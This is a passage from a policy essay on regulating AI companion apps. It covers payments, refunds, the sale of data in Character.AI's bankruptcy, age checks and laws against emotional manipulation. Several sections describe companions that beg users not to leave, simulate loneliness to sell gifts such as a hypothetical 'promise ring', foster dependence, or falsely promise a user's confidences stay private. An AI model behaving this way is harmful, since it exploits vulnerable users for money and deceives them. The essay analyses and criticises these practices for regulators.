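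The Authority extended its investigation to five more of BT's clients to find out whether the failings were isolated. It alleged that BT had breached its duties to check clients and to assess and control risks. BT settled the case. The Authority noted that BT had been frank about its failings and had promised a wide review.

Carelessness seems enough to explain BT's missing records, and the report does not accuse the company of protecting crooked sellers. A phone company earns its share of each call whether or not it has checked the seller, and nobody notices a missing record until something goes wrong. BT was among the largest and most closely regulated companies in the trade, yet the problem came to light only after one customer complained. A rule requiring app stores to vet companion companies would need regular inspections, or the stores' records might have the same gaps.

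### When the carrier gives up

Refunds and safeguards cost the phone company money too, and it may leave the business instead. Bell Canada applied in December 1988 to close its 976 numbers, which carried recorded and live announcements. The Canadian telecommunications regulator had just ordered it to notify customers whose 976 charges passed $50 in a billing period, to give callers 20 seconds to hang up for free, and to offer call blocking for a one-time $10 fee.

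Bell was especially vulnerable because, under its contracts, it bought the debts callers owed the sellers and absorbed the loss if callers did not pay. According to the CRTC (1989), the regulator, Bell charged sellers 5% of revenue for billing in 1988 and wrote off more than 10%. Bell also estimated that its offices had received more than 70,000 complaint calls that year, though the regulator suspected the figure was too high.

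Several sellers offered to pay for refunds, and Bell proposed to credit the customer and deduct the amount from the seller's account. One seller, Telephun, objected that Bell was too generous with refunds and that parents should control their own children.

The regulator called cancellation an "extreme response". It concluded that the service could probably cover its costs if sellers paid for refunds and Bell did not have to introduce the three safeguards, which were meant to give everyone enough warning. With all three in place, the service was unlikely to cover its costs.

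In the United States, AT&T stopped billing for 900 numbers in the early 2000s, and Verizon, the last large carrier to offer the service, stopped around the end of 2012. By then callers could find the same entertainment online and pay by card.

### Cancelling a subscription

Most AI companions charge by subscription, so users need a way to stop future payments at least as often as they need a refund. The main US federal law on this is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA). It requires a company that sells an automatically renewing subscription online to disclose the terms clearly before taking the customer's payment details, get informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

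The FTC used ROSCA in its complaints about renewals at JDI Dating and cancellation at Match. The law's largest result so far came in September 2025, when Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for customers, to settle claims that it had signed people up for Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel.

The law does not define "simple". The FTC tried to define it in October 2024 with its "click to cancel" rule, which required cancelling to be at least as easy as signing up. In a provision especially relevant to AI companions, the rule barred companies from making customers talk to a representative, including a chatbot, to cancel unless they had also had to talk to one to sign up. An earlier draft would also have stopped companies from making counter-offers to departing customers without first asking whether they wanted to hear them, but the FTC dropped that part.

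A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, days before most of it was due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a required preliminary study of costs and benefits. In 2026 the FTC restarted the rulemaking from the first stage. Until it finishes, it has to argue case by case that a cancellation process is not simple.

Rauh and colleagues audited five companion apps and found that most did not clearly explain how to unsubscribe. But a customer who subscribed through Apple can cancel in her phone's settings, without a chatbot's pleas to stay. This may be the most useful protection app stores give companion users, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether those pleas are manipulative. A customer who subscribed on the company's own website has to use whatever cancellation process the company provides.

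### App stores and cards

App stores and card companies now occupy much the same position as the phone companies once did.

| Who carries the payment | How long it holds the money | Who can return it | Can it refuse the seller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US phone company, 900 number | Typically about two months | The phone company, after a dispute | Yes |
| UK phone company, under the Order | At least 30 days | The seller, by a deadline | Yes, and it must check first |
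| App store | Usually some weeks | The store, at its discretion | Yes, by removing the app |
| Card companies and banks | Usually days, unless the bank keeps a reserve | The customer's bank, by reversing the charge | Yes |

An app store would find it easiest to copy the British rules. It already registers developers, reviews their apps, collects the money, pays out later and decides on refunds. It is also well paid for this. Apple's standard commission is 30% of a sale, with lower rates for small developers and long-standing subscribers, while AT&T's billing fee was usually 10%. A legislator could reasonably ask it to publish the number of refunds requested and granted for each companion app. A sudden rise would be the kind of warning the FTC expected service bureaus to notice.

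Card payment systems are better at reversing charges than at preventing them. American credit card holders have had a statutory right to dispute billing errors since the 1970s, which is why the 900-Number Rule exempted most calls paid for by card. Banks also keep a reserve from merchants they consider risky, often a share of each sale held for several months. The reserve works like the 30-day hold, but the bank sets it to protect itself from losses, and it may not protect customers who never complain.

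Paying on the web removes the app store from this chain. Companies have a strong reason to prefer web payments because they avoid the store's commission, and since 2025 American courts have made it much easier for apps to send iPhone users to a website to pay. A user who accepts a 20% discount to pay there may not realise that she is also giving up Apple's refund process and cancellation page.

None of these intermediaries can do much for a user who knew the price, knew she was talking to software and spent $400 during a bad month. No one misled her and the company supplied what it sold, so a dispute would fail under the card rules, as it would have under the 900-Number Rule. A cooling-off period would help her more. If she bought a large pack of tokens at one in the morning, she could return the unspent ones the next day without proving that anyone had done wrong. The company would lose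 very little, because it has no computing costs for tokens that haven't been used.

### Who decides which services survive

A company that carries payments can refuse a seller for fraud, or merely because it finds the seller embarrassing. Visa had good grounds for dropping Crescent's pornography sites, because so many of their customers had got their money back. By contrast, AT&T once tried to remove phone sex from its 900 numbers by withholding payment from the sellers. Horwood believed that BT had introduced its PIN under pressure from "the moral lobby".

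Card companies have since faced similar pressure. In August 2021 OnlyFans announced a ban on sexually explicit material, which it blamed on its banks, but reversed the decision within a week after creators protested. In July 2025 the game shops Steam and Itch.io removed or hid many adult games after campaigners lobbied payment companies. Mastercard said that it had not evaluated any games and that it allowed all lawful purchases. It is often hard to tell who is responsible, because a shop can blame its payment processor, which can blame the bank or the card network.

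Companies that sell sexual AI companions face the same risk, and app stores already exclude openly pornographic apps. Demand continues despite such bans, so the product moves to websites, where customers lose the store's refunds and cancellation page. If card companies refuse those sites too, the remaining ones may take cryptocurrency payments, which nobody can reverse, and users with the most embarrassing purchases would then have less protection than anyone else.

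Bell Canada could not drop its 976 sellers without permission from the regulator, which first had to hear from the sellers, examine Bell's costs and consider milder solutions. An American AI companion company that loses its card processor usually gets no such hearing. A fair rule might let payment companies act at once on evidence of fraud, such as a high rate of reversed charges, but require them to give reasons and allow an appeal when they object only to lawful content. Payment companies would dislike this, and they could point out that they face legal risks if a site turns out to host something illegal.

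### When the seller fails

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It blamed high costs, possible liability from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators, and listed more than 200 creditors and other parties, according to Bot Mutiny. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that subscriptions and billing would continue for the time being and that it would close the platform if no buyer would run it. Users could download their data or delete their accounts.

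If the service stopped, a subscriber paying $9.99 a month risked losing only part of one payment, which she could probably recover from her bank. A fund like the British one would also have covered the loss, because independent trustees held its money, presumably out of reach of the seller's creditors. A 1% levy on Character.AI's peak revenue of $5.3 million a month would have raised enough to refund about 5,300 such payments a month.

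The users' conversations were a greater worry. Two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general told the court that the company held private chats about users' mental health, relationships and emotional struggles, and called for protections in any sale. They also feared that a buyer could reverse the limits Character.AI had voluntarily placed on minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that their filing quoted a chatbot that posed as a therapist during a test by consumer groups and promised that anything the user shared "stays just between you and me".

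American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data if the company's privacy policy forbids passing it on. The court may then need advice from a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who examines how the sale would affect customers. Character.AI argued that its policy allowed the transfer, and at the end of October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). A draft sale contract then left out all nine conditions that the states had set (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

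In mid-November Character.AI chose an opening bidder for the auction, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day and offered $10 million. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it identify the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

Forty-two attorneys general objected to a planned auction of Character.AI users' private chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) says the sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Under the proposed terms, the buyer did not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete data when users asked, and could resell the chats.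 According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), North Carolina's attorney general later announced that the court had ordered an ombudsman to review any sale of user data.

Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's bankruptcy auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, and Disney won a $20 million licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the winning bid at $24.7 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said users' information would move with the platform so that they could keep their characters and chat histories, but that no accounts or data belonging to users under 18 would be transferred.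 The court was due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December.

Pressure from the states may well have helped get children's accounts excluded from the sale. But the company can exclude only the accounts it knows belong to children, and accounts of children who gave a false age will presumably be sold as adult accounts. The price, which also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models, comes to less than $2 per adult American account.

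The company's defence also has some merit, because many users would want the transfer. If the platform closes, a woman who has talked to the same character for two years loses it, and she can't continue the conversation with a file of old messages. Deleting everyone's chats to protect former users would therefore hurt current ones. The court could instead let the buyer keep the accounts of people who agree to move and require it to delete the rest after a few months. BT's PIN suggests that far fewer people would agree than had used the service, so the buyer would pay less. That would leave less money for Character.AI's creditors, who may include people with claims that its chatbots harmed them.

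## Keeping children off adult services

Character.AI has difficulty telling which accounts belong to children. American phone companies had much the same problem in the 1980s with recorded sex lines, known as dial-a-porn. They knew which household had made a call, but not whether the caller was a parent or a 12-year-old. However, each line had a subscriber who paid the bill and could decide which services the household's phone could reach.

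### Cards, codes and scrambling

In 1983 Congress made it a crime to sell obscene or indecent phone calls to anyone under 18. The Constitution does not protect obscene material, but it gives adults a right to sexual material that is indecent but not obscene. Sellers had a defence if they screened callers by methods that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved. The FCC needed three attempts to write the screening rules, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989).

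Under the first version, a seller could either operate only between 9pm and 8am Eastern Time or take payment by credit card before playing the message. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the restricted hours because they shut out adults all day while a teenager could still call at night. It also noted that card payment was practical only for live calls, according to the court's opinion in *Dial Information Services Corporation of New York v. Thornburgh* (1991). Recordings typically lasted 30 seconds to two minutes, so they presumably cost too little to be worth a card transaction.

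In 1985 the FCC replaced the restricted hours with access codes. A caller applied in writing, and the seller mailed a code if it concluded the applicant was an adult. The court sent these rules back too, because the FCC had not properly considered devices that block calls from a customer's own phone. The third version, in 1987, let sellers scramble their messages so that callers needed a descrambler, which only adults could buy. The court accepted the combination of credit cards, codes and scrambling in January 1988, but told the FCC to look again if a less restrictive technology appeared.

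### The total ban

In April 1988, before it was clear whether the rules worked, Congress banned indecent commercial calls to anyone, including adults, with penalties of up to $50,000 or six months in prison. Sable, a dial-a-porn company in Los Angeles, challenged the law.

The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the ban on indecent calls in 1989, although a majority upheld the ban on obscene ones. It held that the government could restrict lawful speech to protect children only by the least restrictive means. The Court found no evidence for the government's argument that enterprising teenagers would get round the cards and codes, since nobody had tried the FCC's rules for long enough to know. A federal prosecutor had told Congress that access codes and screening would almost eliminate calls by minors, though he admitted they were not foolproof.

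Justice Scalia agreed with the result but pointed out that it depended on a value judgment about how many children could get through before the risk became unacceptable. He thought that the more explicit the permitted material was, the more reasonable it was to demand a stricter check. AI companions require the same judgment, because any check that admits adults will let in some children.

### Blocked until the subscriber asks

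In November 1989 Congress tried again, with the Helms Amendment. A phone company that collected payment for dial-a-porn now had to block it, where technically feasible, until the subscriber asked for access in writing. Sellers could avoid the block by billing customers themselves, but they still had to use credit cards, access codes or scrambling. They also had to tell the phone company that their messages were indecent, so that the company did not have to judge the messages itself.

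The sellers preferred the system already used in New York, where dial-a-porn was available unless a subscriber asked for a free block. The Ninth Circuit's *Information Providers' Coalition for Defense of the First Amendment v. FCC* (1991) compares the two systems to opting in and opting out. A trial judge in New York sided with the sellers, but the Second Circuit reversed, noting that subscribers had blocked only 4% of the area's 4.6 million residential lines in more than two years.

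That figure is weaker evidence than the court thought, because many households had no children and some adults wanted the service. A survey finding that half of households were unaware of dial-a-porn or of blocking is more persuasive, since parents cannot block a service they have never heard of. The court also worried that parents would first learn of a child's calls from the monthly bill.

The Ninth Circuit also upheld the new rule. It compared the written request to asking for an adult magazine that a shop keeps under the counter. The opt-out system was less effective because blocking by local phone companies had not stopped children from ringing sex lines in other states. The court also repeated an advocacy group's claim that children made over 70% of dial-a-porn calls. The claim would have been hard to establish because phone records do not show a caller's age.

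The opt-in rule also burdened adults, much as BT's PIN later did. The American courts accepted this burden because any adult who asked could still have the service. The FCC acknowledged that a child could use an unblocked phone elsewhere.

The FTC's 900-Number Rule barred sellers from aiming advertisements for pay-per-call services at children under 12 unless the service was genuinely educational. The rule covered advertisements in publications and programmes if more than half the audience was under 12. Such a rule protects children without age checks, but it would do little to limit advertisements for AI companions on social media, where children that young are rarely a majority of the audience.

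### The British duty to check and refund

Britain's premium-rate Order gives the seller most of the responsibility for keeping children off adult services. Article 47 bans sellers from providing chat lines, virtual chat, live entertainment, sexual content or gambling to anyone under 18. Article 48 requires them to check a customer's age before providing the service, keep a written record of the check, and refund the bill payer if they discover that a minor has used the service. Sellers must keep the records for at least two years. Articles 47 and 48 were numbered 49 and 50 in the 2023 draft.

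Mobile companies wanted to be required only to make "all reasonable endeavours" to keep children out. Ofcom refused because it considered the risk of harm high, citing the services' content and the financial harm that addictive services could cause. The phone company VMO2 objected that a child might use a device on which an adult had already passed the age check. Ofcom replied that sellers had to plan for this, for example by checking again later, but it did not prescribe a method.

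The refund is a useful addition because it gives the seller a financial reason to make the check work. A parent can get the money back without proving that the seller was careless. But the seller owes only what the child spent, so it owes nothing if the companion is free.

Most of the Order's spending limits do not apply to chatbots, but the age checks apply somewhat more widely. Ofcom's draft defines a sexual content service as one intended to stimulate the customer's sexual interests or desires, and does not require a phone call or a human speaker. A company that charged a sexual AI companion to customers' phone bills would therefore probably have to check their ages, even if the companion communicated only by text. It would probably not have to do so for a companion sold for friendship, or for any companion that customers paid for by card.

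Britain's Online Safety Act covers some services customers pay for by card. Part 5 of the Act requires pornography providers to use age checks so that children are "not normally able" to encounter the material, according to Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties*. Ticking a box to confirm one's age is not enough. PHB's *UK Online Safety Rules and Age Checks* (2026) lists acceptable methods, including matching a photo ID, estimating age from a live image of the face, and checking with a bank or mobile company.

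Part 5 does not cover pornography that consists only of text, even with an emoji added, according to Bristows' *Age Assurance under Part 5 OSA* (2026). That exception makes sense for erotic novels but fits AI companions badly. A companion that sends a nude picture may need an age check under Part 5, while one that role-plays a much more explicit scene in text does not. The Act's separate duties to protect children may apply to some chatbots, but they do not cover all of them.

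### How Paxton changed the test

In 2023 Texas passed a law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. Sites that do not comply face fines of up to $10,000 a day per violation (Easley, 2026, *Screening Speech*). A trial judge blocked the age checks, applying much the same test as in *Sable*, but the US Supreme Court upheld them six to three in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025).

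The government had to prove less in Paxton than in Sable. In Sable, the Court applied strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason for the law and the least restrictive way of achieving its aim. In Paxton, it applied intermediate scrutiny, so the state needed only an important reason and a law that did not burden substantially more lawful speech than necessary. Texas therefore did not have to show that filters on children's devices, or some other measure that did not affect adults, would work less well.

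Justice Thomas reasoned that a state may keep minors away from material that is obscene for them, and that it can do so only by checking ages. In his view, adults had no right to avoid the check, so the burden on them was incidental. He distinguished earlier cases because they concerned bans on speech to both adults and minors. He also noted that 95% of American teenagers now have access to a smartphone.

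Justice Kagan replied that the law called for strict scrutiny because it singled out speech by its content and burdened adults who wanted to see it. Unlike the majority, she would have required the state to show that it had limited no more adult speech than it needed to, but she did not say that Texas would fail that test.

The ruling may not help a state that wants age checks on all AI companions. A Harvard Law Review comment (2025) on *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* argues that the ruling's logic applies only to sexually explicit material, because no other kind of speech is lawful for adults but unprotected for minors. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to put violent video games in the same category. Calvert (2025), in *Understanding Why the Supreme Court's Ruling in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton Is Narrow*, also warns against reading the decision broadly.

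A state could therefore defend an age check on a sexual companion much more easily than one on a companion that offers only friendship or non-sexual romance. The state might argue that it is regulating a product, not speech. The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* gave that argument some support in 2025, when she declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, though other courts may disagree.

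Even for sexual companions, the Texas threshold is difficult to apply. Somebody can count the videos on a website, but a companion writes something new for each user. One customer's conversations may be almost entirely sexual, while another's may be about homework. A better test in a law written for chatbots would be whether the company lets its characters engage in sexual conversation at all.

### Replika and Character.AI

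In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante did not have to decide whether Replika's conversations were pornographic. Luka claimed to exclude minors, but the app asked new users for a name, an email address and their gender without checking their age.

The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. It found that the company had lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data, had not adequately explained that use, and had no age check when the authority first intervened. Luka had since added one, but the Garante found that it still had flaws. For example, users could change their date of birth after signing up without any further check, so a child who had learned the required age could enter a false date.

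Data protection law is useful here because an AI companion cannot work without processing what its users tell it, so the regulator could act without first finding an injured child or a disputed payment. But the regulator took more than two years to move from the emergency order to the fine, and a better age check may require the company to collect more personal data.

Character.AI went further than regulators required. In October 2025, after several families had sued it, the company announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters from 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours of these chats a day, and gradually lowered the limit. They could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. The company said it would identify minors with its own age-estimation software and tools from other companies, including the identity-checking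 firm Persona.

The gradual reduction was sensible, because a teenager who had relied on a character for a year might have found a sudden cut-off distressing. But the policy first affected teenagers who had given their real age. They lost their chats automatically, while those who had lied kept theirs unless the software detected that they were underage.

Software that estimates age will miss some minors and wrongly flag some adults. In an invented example, an app has 20 million users, and a tenth of them are minors. If its software correctly identifies 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, it will miss 200,000 minors and flag 900,000 adults. A third of the people it flags will be adults, who must then prove their age or lose access. The company can lower the threshold for flagging users to catch more minors, but it will then have to ask more adults for proof, which is the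 trade-off Scalia described.

### Exclusion or gentler rules

American states, including California and New York, have mostly regulated how AI companions treat minors rather than barring minors from using them. California's SB 243 gives extra protection to users the company knows are minors, so companies have some incentive not to find out users' ages.

California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in October 2025. It would have kept minors from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He objected that such broad restrictions might amount to a total ban on minors' use of the products.

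That month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in Congress. As introduced, the bill would bar minors from AI companions and require chatbot companies to verify the age of every account holder, including existing ones. Companies could not rely on a date of birth typed in by the user. The bill covers products designed to simulate friendship or emotional interaction as well as sexual ones, so the limits of Paxton would matter a great deal in a legal challenge to the bill.

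A complete ban is easier to write than a rule about how a companion should behave, but it removes whatever good the companion does. Some of the young adults Chen and Hiniker interviewed found comfort in their companions. There is little evidence on whether a lonely 16-year-old would replace an AI companion with friends, another app or nothing. The case for a ban is strongest for sexual companions and for younger children, and weaker for older teenagers who use a companion that is neither sexual nor built to keep them talking.

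### Who should check

A child can open a chatbot account with an email address and use the free version for months, so no parent receives a bill like those that exposed the calls to Talkabout's teenage line. Someone other than a parent therefore has to find out the user's age.

| Who controls access | What the check relies on | An easy way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone company, for dial-a-porn | The subscriber's written request | Using another phone |
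| Companion app or website | An ID, a face scan or the user's behaviour | Moving to an app that does not check |
| App store | The age on the store account | Using the companion's website |
| Maker of the device's operating system | The age entered when setting up the device | Borrowing an adult's device |

The companion company can check age most closely because it sees the conversations, and may notice details that suggest a supposed adult is a child, such as a mention of a maths teacher. But its check is also the most worrying for privacy, because an ID would link a user's legal name to things she may never have told anyone else. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that a company may later try to sell such conversations.

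The company can reduce this risk by hiring an outside firm that tells it only whether the user is an adult. The outside firm still needs to protect or delete the documents. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers who had attacked one of its contractors might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' IDs. Some of these users had sent the photos to dispute a decision about their age. Written requests for dial-a-porn also contained embarrassing information, but they were harder to steal in large numbers.

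If app stores checked ages, users would not have to prove their age to each app. Texas passed a law in 2025 requiring stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. A federal judge blocked the law that December, before it took effect, and compared it to requiring every bookshop to check the age of every customer at the door. Checking ages only for sexual companion apps would burden far fewer people, though the store could not stop a teenager from using a companion's website.

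California took a different approach in another 2025 law, which takes effect in January 2027. It requires operating systems to ask for the user's age or date of birth when someone sets up an account on a device, then send apps the user's age group, which is one of four. Users do not have to show an ID. The app receives much less information about them than it would from a passport, but the age group can be wrong if the person setting up the account enters a false age.

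An age setting on the phone is probably the closest modern equivalent to the Helms Amendment. A parent who sets up a child's phone usually knows the child's age and could leave companions blocked until she decided to allow them. An adult would enter his own age once, without asking anyone's permission. For sexual companions, a legislature could reasonably also require a stronger check, since the harm to children is greater and Paxton makes such a check easier to defend.

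Under parental control, a teenager who talks to an AI companion because he is afraid to tell his parents that he is gay would have to ask them to unblock it. An exception for older teenagers would help him, but it would also admit others whose parents had good reason to say no.

A teenager who cannot open a companion app can turn to a general assistant instead. Blocking teenagers from every assistant to prevent romances with chatbots would also take away help with homework. A rule on how any chatbot may treat a minor would be less drastic, and companies could use a device's age signal to know when to apply it without learning the teenager's name.

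## Emotional pressure as a regulated practice

Age checks restrict who may use an AI companion but don't regulate how it treats its users. An adult may know the price and that she is talking to software, and still pay because the character has made her feel guilty about leaving. The rules for phone lines and dating sites did little to prevent this, because the seller hides nothing from her. A few British and European rules come closer to addressing it, and since late 2025 legislators in several countries have begun to write rules specifically about emotional pressure.

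### Duties towards vulnerable customers

Britain's premium-rate Order contains some of the broadest duties. Article 39 bars companies from providing or promoting a service unless they take "reasonable and proportionate steps" to identify and reduce risks to vulnerable consumers. In Ofcom's draft, where this was article 40, vulnerable consumers were people who, because of something such as age, illness or "emotional distress", were likely to make purchases they would not otherwise make. Ofcom rewrote the definition before it made the Order, which requires companies to consider only vulnerability they could reasonably foresee. Distress is fairly easy to foresee for a company that sells comfort to lonely people.

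Article 40 (Article 41 in the draft) requires companies to take all reasonable steps to prevent their services from harming consumers. Ofcom explained when it published the final rules that this includes harm to mental health, for example through fear, anxiety or distress.

Article 51 of the draft barred sellers of children's services from exploiting a child's "credulity, inexperience or sense of loyalty". The rules on these services are now in article 49. A ten-year-old who spends her pocket money on a present for a chatbot may understand the price. She buys it because she thinks of the character as her friend, and "loyalty" describes that much better than deception does.

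Articles 39 and 40 apply to any company that provides a controlled premium-rate service, so they could cover AI companions that the Order's spending limits do not. A company that charged a text-based companion to customers' phone bills would probably have to comply, whether it offered sex or friendship, but a company that took card payments would not.

Ofcom also dropped a rule that would have suited AI companions well. The previous code of practice required sellers to identify excessive use by any customer and tell the customer about it. BT, VMO2 and the trade body aimm were worried about losing this rule. Ofcom replied that price information and receipts would lead customers to make informed decisions, and that its protections for vulnerable consumers would also help. It also thought excessive use was too complex to define in the Order. The argument about informed decisions is weak for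 companions, because someone who talks to one for six hours a night may know exactly what she is paying and still use it too much. But excessive use is hard to define, and anyone who writes a rule about emotional dependence will face the same difficulty.

### Undue influence in British and EU law

General consumer law also covers card payments. The British and EU ban on undue influence applies only if the trader has some power over the customer. An AI companion company has that power because it can change or delete a character the customer loves, and it knows what the customer has confided.

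Under the British *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, if a trader could reasonably foresee how a practice would affect a particularly vulnerable group, a court considers its effect on an average member of that group instead of an average consumer. The law firm Browne Jacobson explains that these provisions protect vulnerable people even from practices that would not change anyone else's decision. So a plea that most users would dismiss could still be unlawful if the company could foresee its effect on the recently bereaved.

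Britain and the EU also ban two relevant practices outright. A trader may not give customers the impression that they cannot leave the premises until they have agreed to a contract, or tell them that his job or livelihood will be in danger if they don't buy. The second ban applies even if he is telling the truth, so consumer law already treats an appeal to pity as unfair in at least one situation.

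Neither ban covers a chatbot character that says it will be lonely unless it gets a present, because an app is not premises and a chatbot has no livelihood. But a legislature could add a few words to the ban on appeals to pity so that it covers simulated suffering.

### A begging companion under the American test

Suppose an adult called Dana pays $14.99 a month for an AI companion called Theo. At midnight she types that she is going to bed. Theo begs her to stay, saying he hates being alone. When she says goodnight again, he asks for a "promise ring" so that he will know she is coming back. The app shows the price, $9.99, and Dana buys the ring, knowing that it is a picture and that Theo is software.

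To call this unfair, the FTC would first have to show substantial injury. Dana lost only $9.99, but under the FTC's 1980 letter, a small loss to each of many people can be substantial. Suppose the app makes this offer 200,000 times a month and users accept it 4% of the time, but would accept it only 1% of the time after a neutral goodbye. Of the 8,000 rings sold each month, 2,000 would have sold anyway, so the plea produces 6,000 extra sales, worth about $60,000.

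The company would answer that every buyer got what they paid for. The FTC would need evidence that many of them did not really want the ring, such as a surge in refund requests the next morning. Dana's guilt and lost sleep would not usually count as injury.

The FTC would also have to show that Dana could not reasonably have avoided the loss, which is the weakest part of its case. She could have closed the app. After a week she would also know what Theo does at bedtime, and customers can more easily avoid a harm they expect. The farewell experiments give the company some support, since even the most effective plea kept people for only about a minute and a half. But those participants had known the character for 15 minutes, and the FTC would want evidence about users who had known theirs for a year.

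Finally, the FTC would weigh the injury against the benefits. The company could argue that users enjoy a character who misses them, and that gift sales pay for other people's free chats. But Theo could miss Dana without selling her anything, and the shop could offer the ring at noon, separately from his plea. The company seems to get almost all the benefit of combining the plea with the offer, so this part of the test favours the FTC.

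On these facts the FTC would probably lose because Dana could have avoided the purchase. Small changes to the example would matter a good deal:

| Change to the example | Likely effect on the FTC's case |
|---|---|
| Theo begs but offers nothing for sale | Much weaker, because the only harm is emotional |
| Theo falsely says the company will delete him unless Dana buys the ring | Much stronger, and the FTC could simply call it deception |
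| The company makes the offer only to users who have mentioned a recent death | Stronger, because it resembles the sale of fake cures to cancer patients |
| Dana is 12 | Stronger, because a child is less able to resist |
| The app hides the button that closes the chat | Stronger, because the obstacle is no longer only emotional |

The FTC may also cite established public policy as evidence of unfairness, but Congress has barred it from relying mainly on such policy. New state bans on emotional manipulation could therefore support an FTC unfairness case, but they could not replace evidence of injury.

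### Accusations against Replika and OpenAI

In January 2025 three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the FTC to investigate Replika. They accused its maker, Luka, of misrepresenting research on the app's benefits and using made-up testimonials. They also alleged that Replika encouraged users to become emotionally dependent and urged them to upgrade at emotionally or sexually charged moments.

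The claims about research and testimonials are ordinary deception claims and would be easier to prove. The claim about the timing of upgrade offers is closer to Theo's ring, and it would be similarly hard to show that users could not reasonably have avoided the harm. The FTC does not have to act on such a request, and Luka was not among the seven companies it questioned that September.

States sued OpenAI in October 2026, and their cases may lead to a ruling sooner. Their accusations are unproven too. State attorneys general often sue under consumer laws that ban unfair or deceptive practices in much the same words as the FTC Act, so a decision about ChatGPT could influence cases against companion companies. But ChatGPT is a general assistant, and a court might be stricter with a product sold as a girlfriend, or more lenient because the customer asked for affection.

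### Washington's list of banned techniques

One of the most detailed bans is in the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026). The governor signed it on 24 March 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). Companies will have to take reasonable measures to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques" that make a companion start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. The law lists eight, and researchers and users have already reported behaviour that resembles several of them:

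| What the companion may not do with a minor | Similar behaviour in existing products |
|---|---|
| Prompt the user to return for emotional support or companionship | Replika's "proactive check-ins" |
| Mimic a romantic partnership | Replika's "I'd love that" when a tester asked it to be their girlfriend |
| Simulate distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave | Nomi's "Wait, please don't go!" |
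| Ask for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship" | The AI boyfriend who "blocked" a user, who then paid for more messages to win him back |

The other four cover excessive praise, isolation from family and friends, keeping secrets from trusted adults and discouraging breaks.

Theo's offer would probably break the rule on purchases if Dana were a minor, because he linked the ring to her coming back. The AI boyfriend is a harder case because his app charged for messages, and its payment screen may not have mentioned the relationship. A company could let a character start a quarrel, rely on an ordinary message limit to prompt the sale, and then argue that it had never framed the payment as necessary. An avatar that only looks delighted with new clothes would seem to be allowed, unless the delight counted as excessive praise.

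The list protects only users the company knows are minors and users of companions directed at minors. The law's disclosure rules cover other adults, but they have no protection from a companion that makes them feel guilty for saying goodbye.

A breach counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act. Customers can seek an injunction, legal fees and actual damages, which a court may triple, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). But people can sue under the Act only for injury to their business or property. A girl who bought the ring could claim its price, but if she refused and cried for a week, she might have no claim of her own. The state's attorney general could still act for her.

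Oregon's companion law takes effect on the same day, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). It also restricts manipulative engagement with minors. California's first companion law, SB 243, has no equally strong ban, Morgan Lewis notes, so a company that complies with it may still break the newer laws.

### China's rules on dependence

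China has written rules for adults as well as children. Its December 2025 draft would have barred emotional manipulation, services that damage social relationships and false promises that seriously affect users' behaviour, according to Mayer Brown (2026). It would also have prohibited companies from making psychological control or the replacement of social contact a design goal. A regulator could look for such goals in a company's internal documents, but would find it harder to prove that a chatbot had damaged someone's friendships.

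The Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces the draft partly to an American case, Character.AI, which people in Chinese policy circles often cited. In September 2025, a Chinese standards body added "addiction and dependence" on humanlike AI to its list of risks.

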